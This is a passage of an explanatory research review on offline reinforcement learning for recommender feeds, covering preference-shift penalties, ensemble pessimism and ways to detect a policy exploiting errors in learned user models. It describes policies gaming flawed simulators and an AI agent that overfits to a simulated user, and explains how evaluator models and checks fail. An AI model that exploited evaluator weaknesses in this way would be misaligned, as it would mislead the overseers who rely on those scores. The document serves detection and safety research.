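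Removing pessimism made long rollouts necessary. Sims and colleagues showed that a value function can greatly overestimate states from which no rollout continues. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value function's estimate has a weight of 95% after a five-step rollout but less than 1% after 500 steps. Long rollouts therefore rely less on the value function and more on the model's predicted rewards, but the model's errors compound over more steps.

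The table shows average scores when Ni and colleagues ended rollouts at lower levels of disagreement or added an uncertainty penalty. The last two columns leave out tasks on which the method scored zero.

| Version | Legged robots | Legged robots, narrower logs | Robot arm | Maze |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| End at the highest disagreement in the logs | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| End at the 99th percentile | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
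| End at the 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |
| Add a moderate penalty (weight 0.2) | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| Add a heavy penalty (weight 5) | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

Ending rollouts early usually failed badly, and values were severely overestimated when it did. In 21 of 23 tasks lasting 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, far more than the handful of steps typically used.

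This is strong evidence against a general rule that rollouts must be short, but weaker evidence against pessimism. NEUBAY set new best averages on 7 of 33 datasets, but the best pessimistic method had a higher average on each of the four benchmarks (83.6 against 80.1 on the first). NEUBAY was among the best methods on five of seven medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only three of 15 datasets with narrow coverage. On one of those narrow datasets, adding a penalty raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing penalties back where safety is critical.

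Long rollouts would help because they can reveal slow shifts in preferences. The Bayesian policy's experimentation is harder to defend, because an unfamiliar feed could change users' preferences without the policy detecting it.

### Charging for the largest plausible shift

To apply a preference-shift penalty cautiously, a designer assumes that the policy may have changed users a great deal. When models disagree about a shift, the designer can penalize the policy for the largest one any of them predicts. In Carroll and colleagues' objective, this corresponds to using the lowest estimate of how well the chosen items suit the user's initial and natural preferences.

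Suppose that five estimators in the example of extreme users put the share who were shifted at 0.09, 0.10, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.70. A policy that converts half of all moderates gains 0.99 in engagement per user, makes 50.5% of users extreme, and should pay 5 for each shifted user. Its predicted net score depends on which estimate the penalty uses:

| Estimate used | Share shifted | Predicted net score |
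|---|---:|---:|
| Mean of the five | 0.288 | +0.26 |
| Mean plus half a standard deviation | 0.405 | −0.03 |
| Largest of the five | 0.70 | −0.78 |
| Truth | 0.98 | −1.49 |

Using the mean estimate, as a method that averages over models would, still favors converting users. Using the largest estimate prevents this, even though it is well below the true value. The middle row resembles Yu's penalty, which adds a multiple of the uncertainty. Here, adding more than about 0.48 standard deviations makes each conversion a net loss, but the threshold would differ with other estimates.

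A designer has no obvious way to find the right multiple. Yu et al., Rigter et al. and Ni et al. all had a simulator in which they could score finished policies, and the last two groups used it to choose settings for each dataset. A platform can score a finished policy on engagement but not on preference shift. If it tuned the multiple for the highest real engagement, it would tend to choose a small one.

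*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a set of policies that range from pessimistic to optimistic, so the weight doesn't have to be fixed in advance. Designers could then see how much predicted engagement they would give up at each degree of caution, but they would still have to choose a policy without observing the shifts.

If all five estimates had been close to 0.10, using the largest as the penalty would have left a predicted net score of +0.74. The method helps only if at least one model's estimate reflects the danger.

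### Why several models can agree and be wrong

Ensembles are used because models fitted to the same data agree where the data constrain them and disagree elsewhere. *UNIQ* (2026) calls ensemble disagreement a reliable proxy for uncertainty in regions unseen during training, but adds that its scale depends on the task and needs calibration. Ni and colleagues found that more models helped. Their average score on the first robot benchmark rose from 65.9 with five models to 71.6 with 20 and 80.1 with 100.

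*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) reports a less favorable result from simulated control tasks. Disagreement ranked the model's errors well near the training data but less well farther from it. A policy that pushes users into rare states would therefore move them to where disagreement is least reliable as a warning of error.

The members of an ensemble usually have a lot in common. In *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (2021), five predictors of human behavior share the same structure and training data, and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Some methods give each model a different random sample of the data, but *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (2022) notes that some correlation between the models may be inevitable. If the logs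 contain very few people whose preferences changed greatly, so will every sample.

Using the largest of several estimates protects much less against underestimation when the estimators' errors are correlated. Suppose each of five estimators has a 60% chance of putting the share of shifted users below 0.40. If their errors are independent, all five do so only 8% of the time ($0.6^5$). If their errors are identical, all five do so 60% of the time, and adding more estimators doesn't help.

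The networks can also share an assumption, such as the choice model in Carroll and colleagues' method. If the choice model treats a click as evidence of a lasting taste when people often click out of curiosity, all the networks will be wrong about the same users, however much data they have.

Because preferences are hidden, it may be impossible to tell from logged choices whether a reader always liked sensational news or came to like it because of the feed. If the networks all learn the first explanation because it is simpler to learn, they will agree even though there is no evidence against the second.

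A designer could deliberately create disagreement between models by training them with different choice models and different assumptions about users' initial preferences. An adversary like RAMBO's could go further and search, among models that predict the logged choices equally well, for the one that implies the largest preference shift. But if the choices are very weak evidence of preferences, that search may find a large shift for every policy, and the penalty would then no longer distinguish harmful policies from harmless ones.

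### What caution costs the users

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that pessimistic methods avoid poorly covered regions even when their true value might be high. In recommendation, this can favor popular items, as with the Matthew effect. With a preference-shift penalty, pessimism can also keep people's preferences as they are. Suppose a series of introductory videos would benefit a viewer by 0.3, and five models estimate the resulting shift in interests at 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The policy recommends the series if the penalty is the mean estimate, 0.2, but not if it is the largest, 0.5. In that case the viewer never sees the videos, so the system never collects the data that would show the low estimates were right.

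The harm can be greater for someone who arrives in a rare state and needs help to leave it, such as a new user already absorbed in conspiracy theories. Part of the penalty measures the shift from a user's initial preferences, so it increases as this user moves away from extreme ones. Few logged users have made that change, so the models' predictions about it are likely to differ, and a cautious penalty is based on the largest estimate.

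Pessimism also does little to help the policy choose what to show this user. If every available slate is equally uncertain, a soft penalty lowers all their scores by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. The policy then follows the model's raw predictions where they are least reliable.

A hard boundary, by contrast, sends every unknown action to HALT, so if all the actions in the user's state are unknown, their later consequences are identical. Under the formal definition in *MOReL*, an action still receives its immediate reward before the simulation halts, and the policy picks the action with the highest immediate reward. If that reward is engagement, the policy will probably recommend more conspiracy content.

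The theory behind *MOReL* gives no useful guarantee here either. Its bound on the score lost depends on how soon the best policy reaches an unknown state and action. For someone who starts in a state where every action is unknown, the bound is as large as the range of possible scores. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that in the worst case, no method that learns only from the logs can do much better than theirs, so a better form of pessimism can't fully replace the missing data.

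Caution about one group can create an incentive to change another. In the example of extreme users, using the largest estimate adds a penalty of $0.7 \times 5 = 3.5$ for every extreme user, including the 1% who were always extreme. If the estimators assume that moderate users have never shifted, making an always-extreme user moderate removes the 3.5 penalty and loses only 2 in engagement. The policy gains 1.5 by causing a shift that should have carried a penalty of 5. Under the original estimate of 0.09, the penalty removed would have been only 0.45, less than the loss in engagement. Preventing this shift would take an equally cautious estimate for users who are now moderate.

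### Collecting the missing data

The most direct remedy for these problems is to gather more data where the models are unreliable. In *DADAgger* (2023), a learner that imitates an expert queries the expert only in states where an ensemble's predictions disagree, so it needs fewer answers. A platform could similarly focus surveys and small trials on users whose predicted preference shifts vary most between models. No expert knows a user's true preferences, however, so the platform would have to ask the users themselves. It should also survey some users about whom the models agree, since otherwise it would miss errors that all the models share.

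Such trials can be much smaller if the estimator accounts for which slates each user received. Suppose 1,000 users, about ten of them already extreme, see an experimental feed that makes 10% of moderates extreme. That adds 99 extreme users, so an estimator that compares users within the trial would calculate that 91% of the trial's extreme users were shifted, far above the 40% needed to stop the policy. If the estimator did not use the slate data and pooled everyone, the trial would need to include about 6% of the platform's users to reach 40%. Even the small trial makes 99 people extreme, however, and it yields this estimate only if the platform knows users' initial preferences.

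Trials for users whose preferences are already extreme raise fewer objections. A platform could randomly assign each of these users to one of several more varied feeds and ask them over the following weeks whether they welcome the effects. This would provide data on how users leave a rare state, which pessimistic training lacks, without moving anyone else into that state. The feeds could still do harm, so the platform would need users' consent and a rule for stopping the trial.

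### Withholding optimization

Designers can also choose not to optimize where the model is unreliable. A user who enters such a state would get a fixed feed, such as a random mix or a selection made by editors, and the trained policy would resume only when the user returned to a state where the model is reliable. HALT, by contrast, exists only in simulation and doesn't specify what a real person should see. An advantage of using a random mix is that Carroll and colleagues' penalty already treats changes under random recommendations as natural.

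The handover needs a score during training, and that score creates its own incentives. A very low score, as in *MOReL*, teaches the policy to hold users back from any unfamiliar change, including changes they would have made without it, while a high score teaches it to push users toward the handover. Using the model's own prediction as the score brings back the errors that the handover was meant to avoid. If the platform has already shown the fixed feed to many users, including some in rare states, it could base the engagement part of the score on how those users engaged. The preference part would still depend on a model or on asking people.

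The platform must also decide where the model is unreliable, and disagreement between models alone would miss errors that the models share. The platform could supplement it by counting logged users with similar histories. But when Vakalis combined disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data, the combined score ranked errors less well in both tests on new kinds of data, while disagreement by itself remained informative. A simpler rule would limit optimization to feeds that the platform has already tested for as long as it plans to use them. This would give up some engagement and rule out many of the untested policies that the learned model was supposed to evaluate.

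## How can exploitation be detected when preferences cannot be observed?

A platform cannot score a policy by users' true preferences, so it has to look for indirect signs that the policy is exploiting errors in the model. Some checks can be run before anyone sees the new feed, but others need a pilot, in which the policy has already affected real people. Nobody appears to have tried these checks on a preference-shift penalty with real users, and most of the evidence comes from robots, simulated shoppers and simulated users of AI assistants.

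### Testing the simulator on a past change of policy

Before training a new policy, a platform can test whether its user model predicts the effect of a change it has already made. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *UserArena*, using a recorded experiment in which customers of a large Asian shopping platform saw one of two ranking policies. In each of eight simulators, they split 10,000 simulated users between the same two policies and compared the predicted difference in click rate with the real one. The predictions ranged from 0.4% to 215% of the real effect. The closest, from the researchers' own simulator, was 71%. Another simulator had the second-smallest error in click rate on single sessions but predicted only 19% of the effect. A model can match how often people click and still be wrong about how they respond to a new policy.

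A single experiment provides little evidence for judging a simulator. *AlignUSER* (2026), by contrast, uses 55 past experiments on a food platform. *PsyBer-Agent* (2026) compares 500 real users with 500 simulated ones under a single fixed recommender, and acknowledges that agreement between the two groups does not establish how other recommenders would rank in a live test.

This test would also expose a flaw that *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi et al., 2026) identifies in a common way of building simulated users. Developers label each logged conversation after reading all of it, then train a simulator to produce conversations that fit a given label. The label therefore partly reflects what the old system did. In the paper's example, shoppers buy 80% of the time if the system recommends one item and 20% of the time if it recommends another. The old system recommended each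 equally often, so half the logged sessions ended in a purchase. The simulator still produces purchases half the time for a new policy that always recommends the better item, although real shoppers would buy 80% of the time.

Labels for preference change would have the same effect. If developers labeled the users in the earlier example as moderate or extreme based on where they ended up, about 1.1% of simulated users would be extreme whatever the policy did. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend using only traits known before the interaction, or states inferred step by step from the history so far.

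Accuracy on held-out data can mislead in robotics too. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned copies of a simulator that had produced walking policies for a four-legged robot. The fine-tuning data came from a separate physics model, which also served as the test. All 18 copies tested predicted that model's physics better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. Running a known walking policy in each simulator ranked the simulators much better than eight-step error did, although this was a secondary result from one simulated robot.

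A platform could use its model of preference change to simulate several months under one of its old policies, then compare the predicted choices with the recorded ones. A close match would not show that the model is accurate for a policy that pushes users further than any old one did. It also would not show that the model predicts preferences correctly, because the records contain only choices.

### Whether rollouts leave the data

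The platform can measure the distance from each of the policy's simulated histories to the nearest logged history, and do the same for the histories of held-out users. It can then count how often the policy's histories are farther from the logs than 99% of the held-out ones. If the policy stays within the data, this should happen about 1% of the time.

Singh used a distance of this kind to diagnose a failure. The robot's recordings contained 10,000 steps of walking and no falls. Policies trained in three simulators fitted to these recordings had predicted returns between 3.8 and 5.1, compared with 2.1 for a fourth policy trained in the original developers' simulator. In the physics model, the first three policies fell in every episode and the fourth fell in 10%. The simulated states and commands of the first three were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of a good walking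 policy, while those of the fourth were 1.9 times as far. Logs in which almost nobody's tastes change are similar to recordings in which the robot never falls. But Singh made the comparison after the policies had failed, so it does not establish how large a distance should stop a release.

In the example of moderate and extreme users, a distance computed separately for each user would miss the problem, because the logs contain both kinds. The platform also has to compare how common each kind is in the logs and in the new policy's rollouts. Extreme users make up 1.1% of users in the logs but 50.5% in the rollouts, a difference that should raise concern.

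That comparison works only if the simulator predicts the conversions. If it wrongly predicts that nobody changes, the simulated users stay in familiar states that real users would leave. The platform should therefore also examine the slates, which it knows exactly. If the policy shows one kind of slate for fifty sessions in a row and nobody in the logs has had such a feed, the prediction is an extrapolation, even if every simulated user looks ordinary.

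### How disagreement grows along a rollout

The predictions of an ensemble's members usually diverge as a rollout gets longer. A platform can plot this divergence for the new policy and an old one, and treat a faster rise under the new policy as a warning.

In Singh's audit, disagreement among five networks had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the original simulator's errors after 100 steps. Part of this correlation arises because errors grow along any rollout, so any quantity that increases with time will correlate with them. With the rollout and the step number held fixed, the correlation was 0.42. The simulator may also have trained on the test data, which would inflate both correlations.

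The disagreement was far too small. Real outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation 4.6% of the time, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. To reach 68%, Singh would have had to multiply the spread by 6.6 after one step and by 31 after 100 steps. A warning threshold chosen from one-step predictions would therefore be much too lenient at the end of a long rollout, where slow preference shifts show up.

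Coverage was low partly because the software gave every network the ensemble's average prediction as its next input, which kept the networks' separate errors from building up. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%. An ensemble of preference models should likewise simulate a separate history of choices for each member. Singh also corrected much of the remaining error with a multiplier for each rollout length, fitted to recorded outcomes. A platform could fit such multipliers for choices, but not for preferences, because it has no record of them. If all the models make the same mistake, the spread stays small however long the rollout is.

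### Scoring the policy with a second model during training

The platform can hold back some data, fit a second user model to it, and use that model to score saved versions of the policy as training proceeds. If the training model's score keeps rising while the second model's score falls, the policy is probably exploiting the training model.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports this pattern for an AI agent trained with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user nearly always gave its most likely reply, the agent's reward rose faster and higher than with a more varied simulated user. That agent kept its high scores with the simulated user it had trained with, but did worse when a different language model played the user. The scores of the agent trained with more varied replies fell much less after the same change.

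In the example of extreme users, a second estimator fitted to other users from the same logs would make the same error and so would not reveal it. Suppose instead that the second estimator's logs included the trial described earlier, which reached a tenth of users, so that it attributed 52% of extreme users to the policy. As training raised the conversion rate from 10% to 50%, the first estimator's score would rise from +0.15 to +0.76, while the second's would fall from −0.08 to −0.32. The second score would still be far from the true score of −1.49, but the two would move in opposite directions early enough to stop training.

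The second model should therefore use a different choice model and data from different policies. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), makes the general point that a model's value as an evaluator depends on its independence from the system it evaluates, and that shared data can make both fail together.

Designers can also search for exploits directly. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) trains a simulator against an adversary that looks for the policy with the largest gap between real and predicted value. A platform can't compute real value when that value depends on unobserved preferences, but it could look for the policy on which two user models disagree most.

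Checks for exploitation also need testing. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu et al., 2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work. Three existing sets of evaluation measures each detected only five or six faults, and their combined scores even favored the users told to approve broken work. Measures of the whole population could look normal while individual simulated users ignored a constraint or behaved out of character. The paper's own measures detected all ten faults, but the same researchers had chosen those faults. A platform could run a similar test by programming the preferences of simulated users, training a policy known to exploit the learned model, and seeing which checks detect it.

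### What choices in a pilot can and cannot reveal

In a pilot, the platform shows the new feed to a limited number of people and compares their choices with the model's predictions. A clear mismatch is strong evidence that the model is wrong under the new policy, but a match is much weaker evidence that it is right, because different preferences can produce the same choices.

Take the circle of preferences again, with dry journalism at 0° and sensational news at 90°, and a slate that contains equal amounts of each. Under the choice model of Carroll and colleagues, a reader with preference $\theta$ and consistency $\beta$ picks sensational news with probability

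$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\sin\theta - \cos\theta)}} .$$

A reader at 90° with a consistency of 1 picks it 73% of the time, and so does a reader at 60° with a consistency of 2.73. If both began at 0°, the first has shifted 1.5 times as far as the second, but we cannot distinguish them by their choices from this slate, however many we observe.

A different slate would distinguish the reader at 90° from the reader at 60°. If the alternative to dry journalism lies at 180°, the reader at 90° picks dry journalism half the time and the reader at 60° picks it 94% of the time. But the policy decides which slates people see, so a policy that narrows the feed also removes the evidence of how far it has shifted their preferences.

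Averages also hide differences between people. If every reader picks sensational news half the time, the platform records the same overall rate as if half the readers picked it 90% of the time and the rest 10%. Tracking individual readers helps distinguish the two cases, because a reader's first two picks match 50% of the time if all readers are alike and 82% of the time if they are split. This calculation assumes that tastes stay the same between the two picks, which is in doubt here.

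Stronger assumptions can make preferences recoverable. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) gives conditions under which a user's initial preferences can be identified from reactions to recommendations. The result assumes that people move toward content they already lean toward and away from content they dislike. If real people's preferences change differently, the same calculation could give the wrong initial preferences.

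The unpenalized policy that Carroll and colleagues trained in their learned model would also have passed a pilot that measured only engagement, because the model's large error was in its estimates of natural preferences.

### Comparing treated users with a control group

A control group can reveal a policy's effect without any estimate of what each person used to like. The platform assigns people at random to the new policy or to random recommendations, so the groups start out alike on average. If the groups' preferences later differ by more than chance would explain, the recommendations caused the difference.

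But while the groups see different feeds, they also choose from different items, so their choices would differ even if nobody had changed. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google avoided this problem when testing whether the ads on its search page changed users' willingness to click on later ads. The researchers showed two groups of users different ads for an extended period, then treated both groups identically. Any difference that remained came from changes in the users. The researchers had found it "basically impossible" to isolate these changes by modeling alone.

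Such studies usually took about three months. To get results sooner, the researchers added a second group, made up of different people each day, who received the new treatment for only that day. Comparing this group with the long-term group showed changes as they happened. Across ten changes to the ad system, people's willingness to click moved gradually toward a new level. The findings contributed to Google's decision to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. The method measured average ad clicking rather than preferences, but it detected a lasting change in real people that an ordinary comparison of click rates would not have isolated.

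A platform could end a pilot in the same way, by showing both groups the same varied slates. In the example of extreme users, suppose each group has 1,000 people. Suppose also that random recommendations convert moderates as rarely as the old policies did, and that the platform can recognize extreme users from their choices on the shared slates. It would find about 11 extreme users in the control group and 505 in the treated group. With the individual estimator, the platform would still attribute only about 46 of the 505 to the policy. By comparing the groups, it would attribute 494 to the policy without using anyone's history.

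By then, the policy has made about 495 people extreme. A much smaller pilot would be enough to detect an effect this large. With 20 people in each group, the platform would expect about ten extreme users under the new policy and probably none under random recommendations. Starting with a few dozen people and adding more only if the groups stay similar would limit the harm.

The comparison can miss a shift in tastes if the people who changed most leave the platform before the shared slates begin, so the platform must count the people who left each group. Some changes may also fade during the shared period, which would make the shift look smaller than it was.

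### No one's own counterfactual appears in the data

The control group shows how other people's preferences developed, and never how a treated person's would have developed under random recommendations. Let $p_1$ be the share of extreme users under the new policy and $p_0$ the share in the control group. The share of people who are extreme because of the policy, and would otherwise have been moderate, must lie between

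$$\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0) \quad\text{and}\quad \min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0) .$$

In the example, these limits are 49.4% and 50.5%, which leaves little doubt. But if 10% of both groups were extreme, the policy might have changed nobody, or it might have made 10% of people extreme and a different 10% moderate. The limits would then be 0% and 10%, and a larger pilot would not narrow them. Measuring preferences before the pilot would help, because the platform could then compare people who started out alike.

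This matters for the penalty of Carroll and colleagues, which compares each user with their own natural path. A pilot can show that the predicted paths are wrong on average for some group of people, but it can't confirm that they are right for any one person.

### How large a pilot has to be

Small pilots detect common effects but miss rare ones. If a policy puts each user in a harmful state with probability 0.1%, the chance that a pilot of $n$ people includes no harmed users is $0.999^n$, which is 37% for 1,000 people and 5% for 3,000. On a platform with 100 million users, the same policy would harm about 100,000.

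Finding one such person doesn't prove that the policy was responsible, because some people reach the same state without it. If 0.1% of the control group and 0.2% of treated users reach it, the platform needs about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Mistakes in identifying the state raise that number. If the platform wrongly flags 1% of ordinary users, a control group of 1,000 will contain about ten false cases and one real one.

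Adding participants can't make up for ending a pilot too soon. If the harmful state takes fifty sessions to develop, a ten-session pilot will find nobody in it, even with a million participants.

### Why asking people afterwards is not enough

Surveys can reveal preferences that choices don't, such as whether a reader regrets time spent on sensational news. But if the survey comes after the pilot, the policy may already have changed those preferences. Bob, from the earlier example, would say at the end that he likes his feed of conspiracy theories. Asking him what he used to like doesn't solve the problem, since his memory of his old preferences may have changed too.

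The platform could instead survey both groups before and after the pilot. The first survey would record people's preferences and the changes they would welcome, and the second would show whether treated users' preferences changed differently from the control group's. The platform could then distinguish a reader who wanted to follow more science news and now does from one who wanted to avoid conspiracy theories and now seeks them out. The surveys would still miss changes that nobody thought to ask about, and people who answer them may respond to a feed differently from those who refuse.
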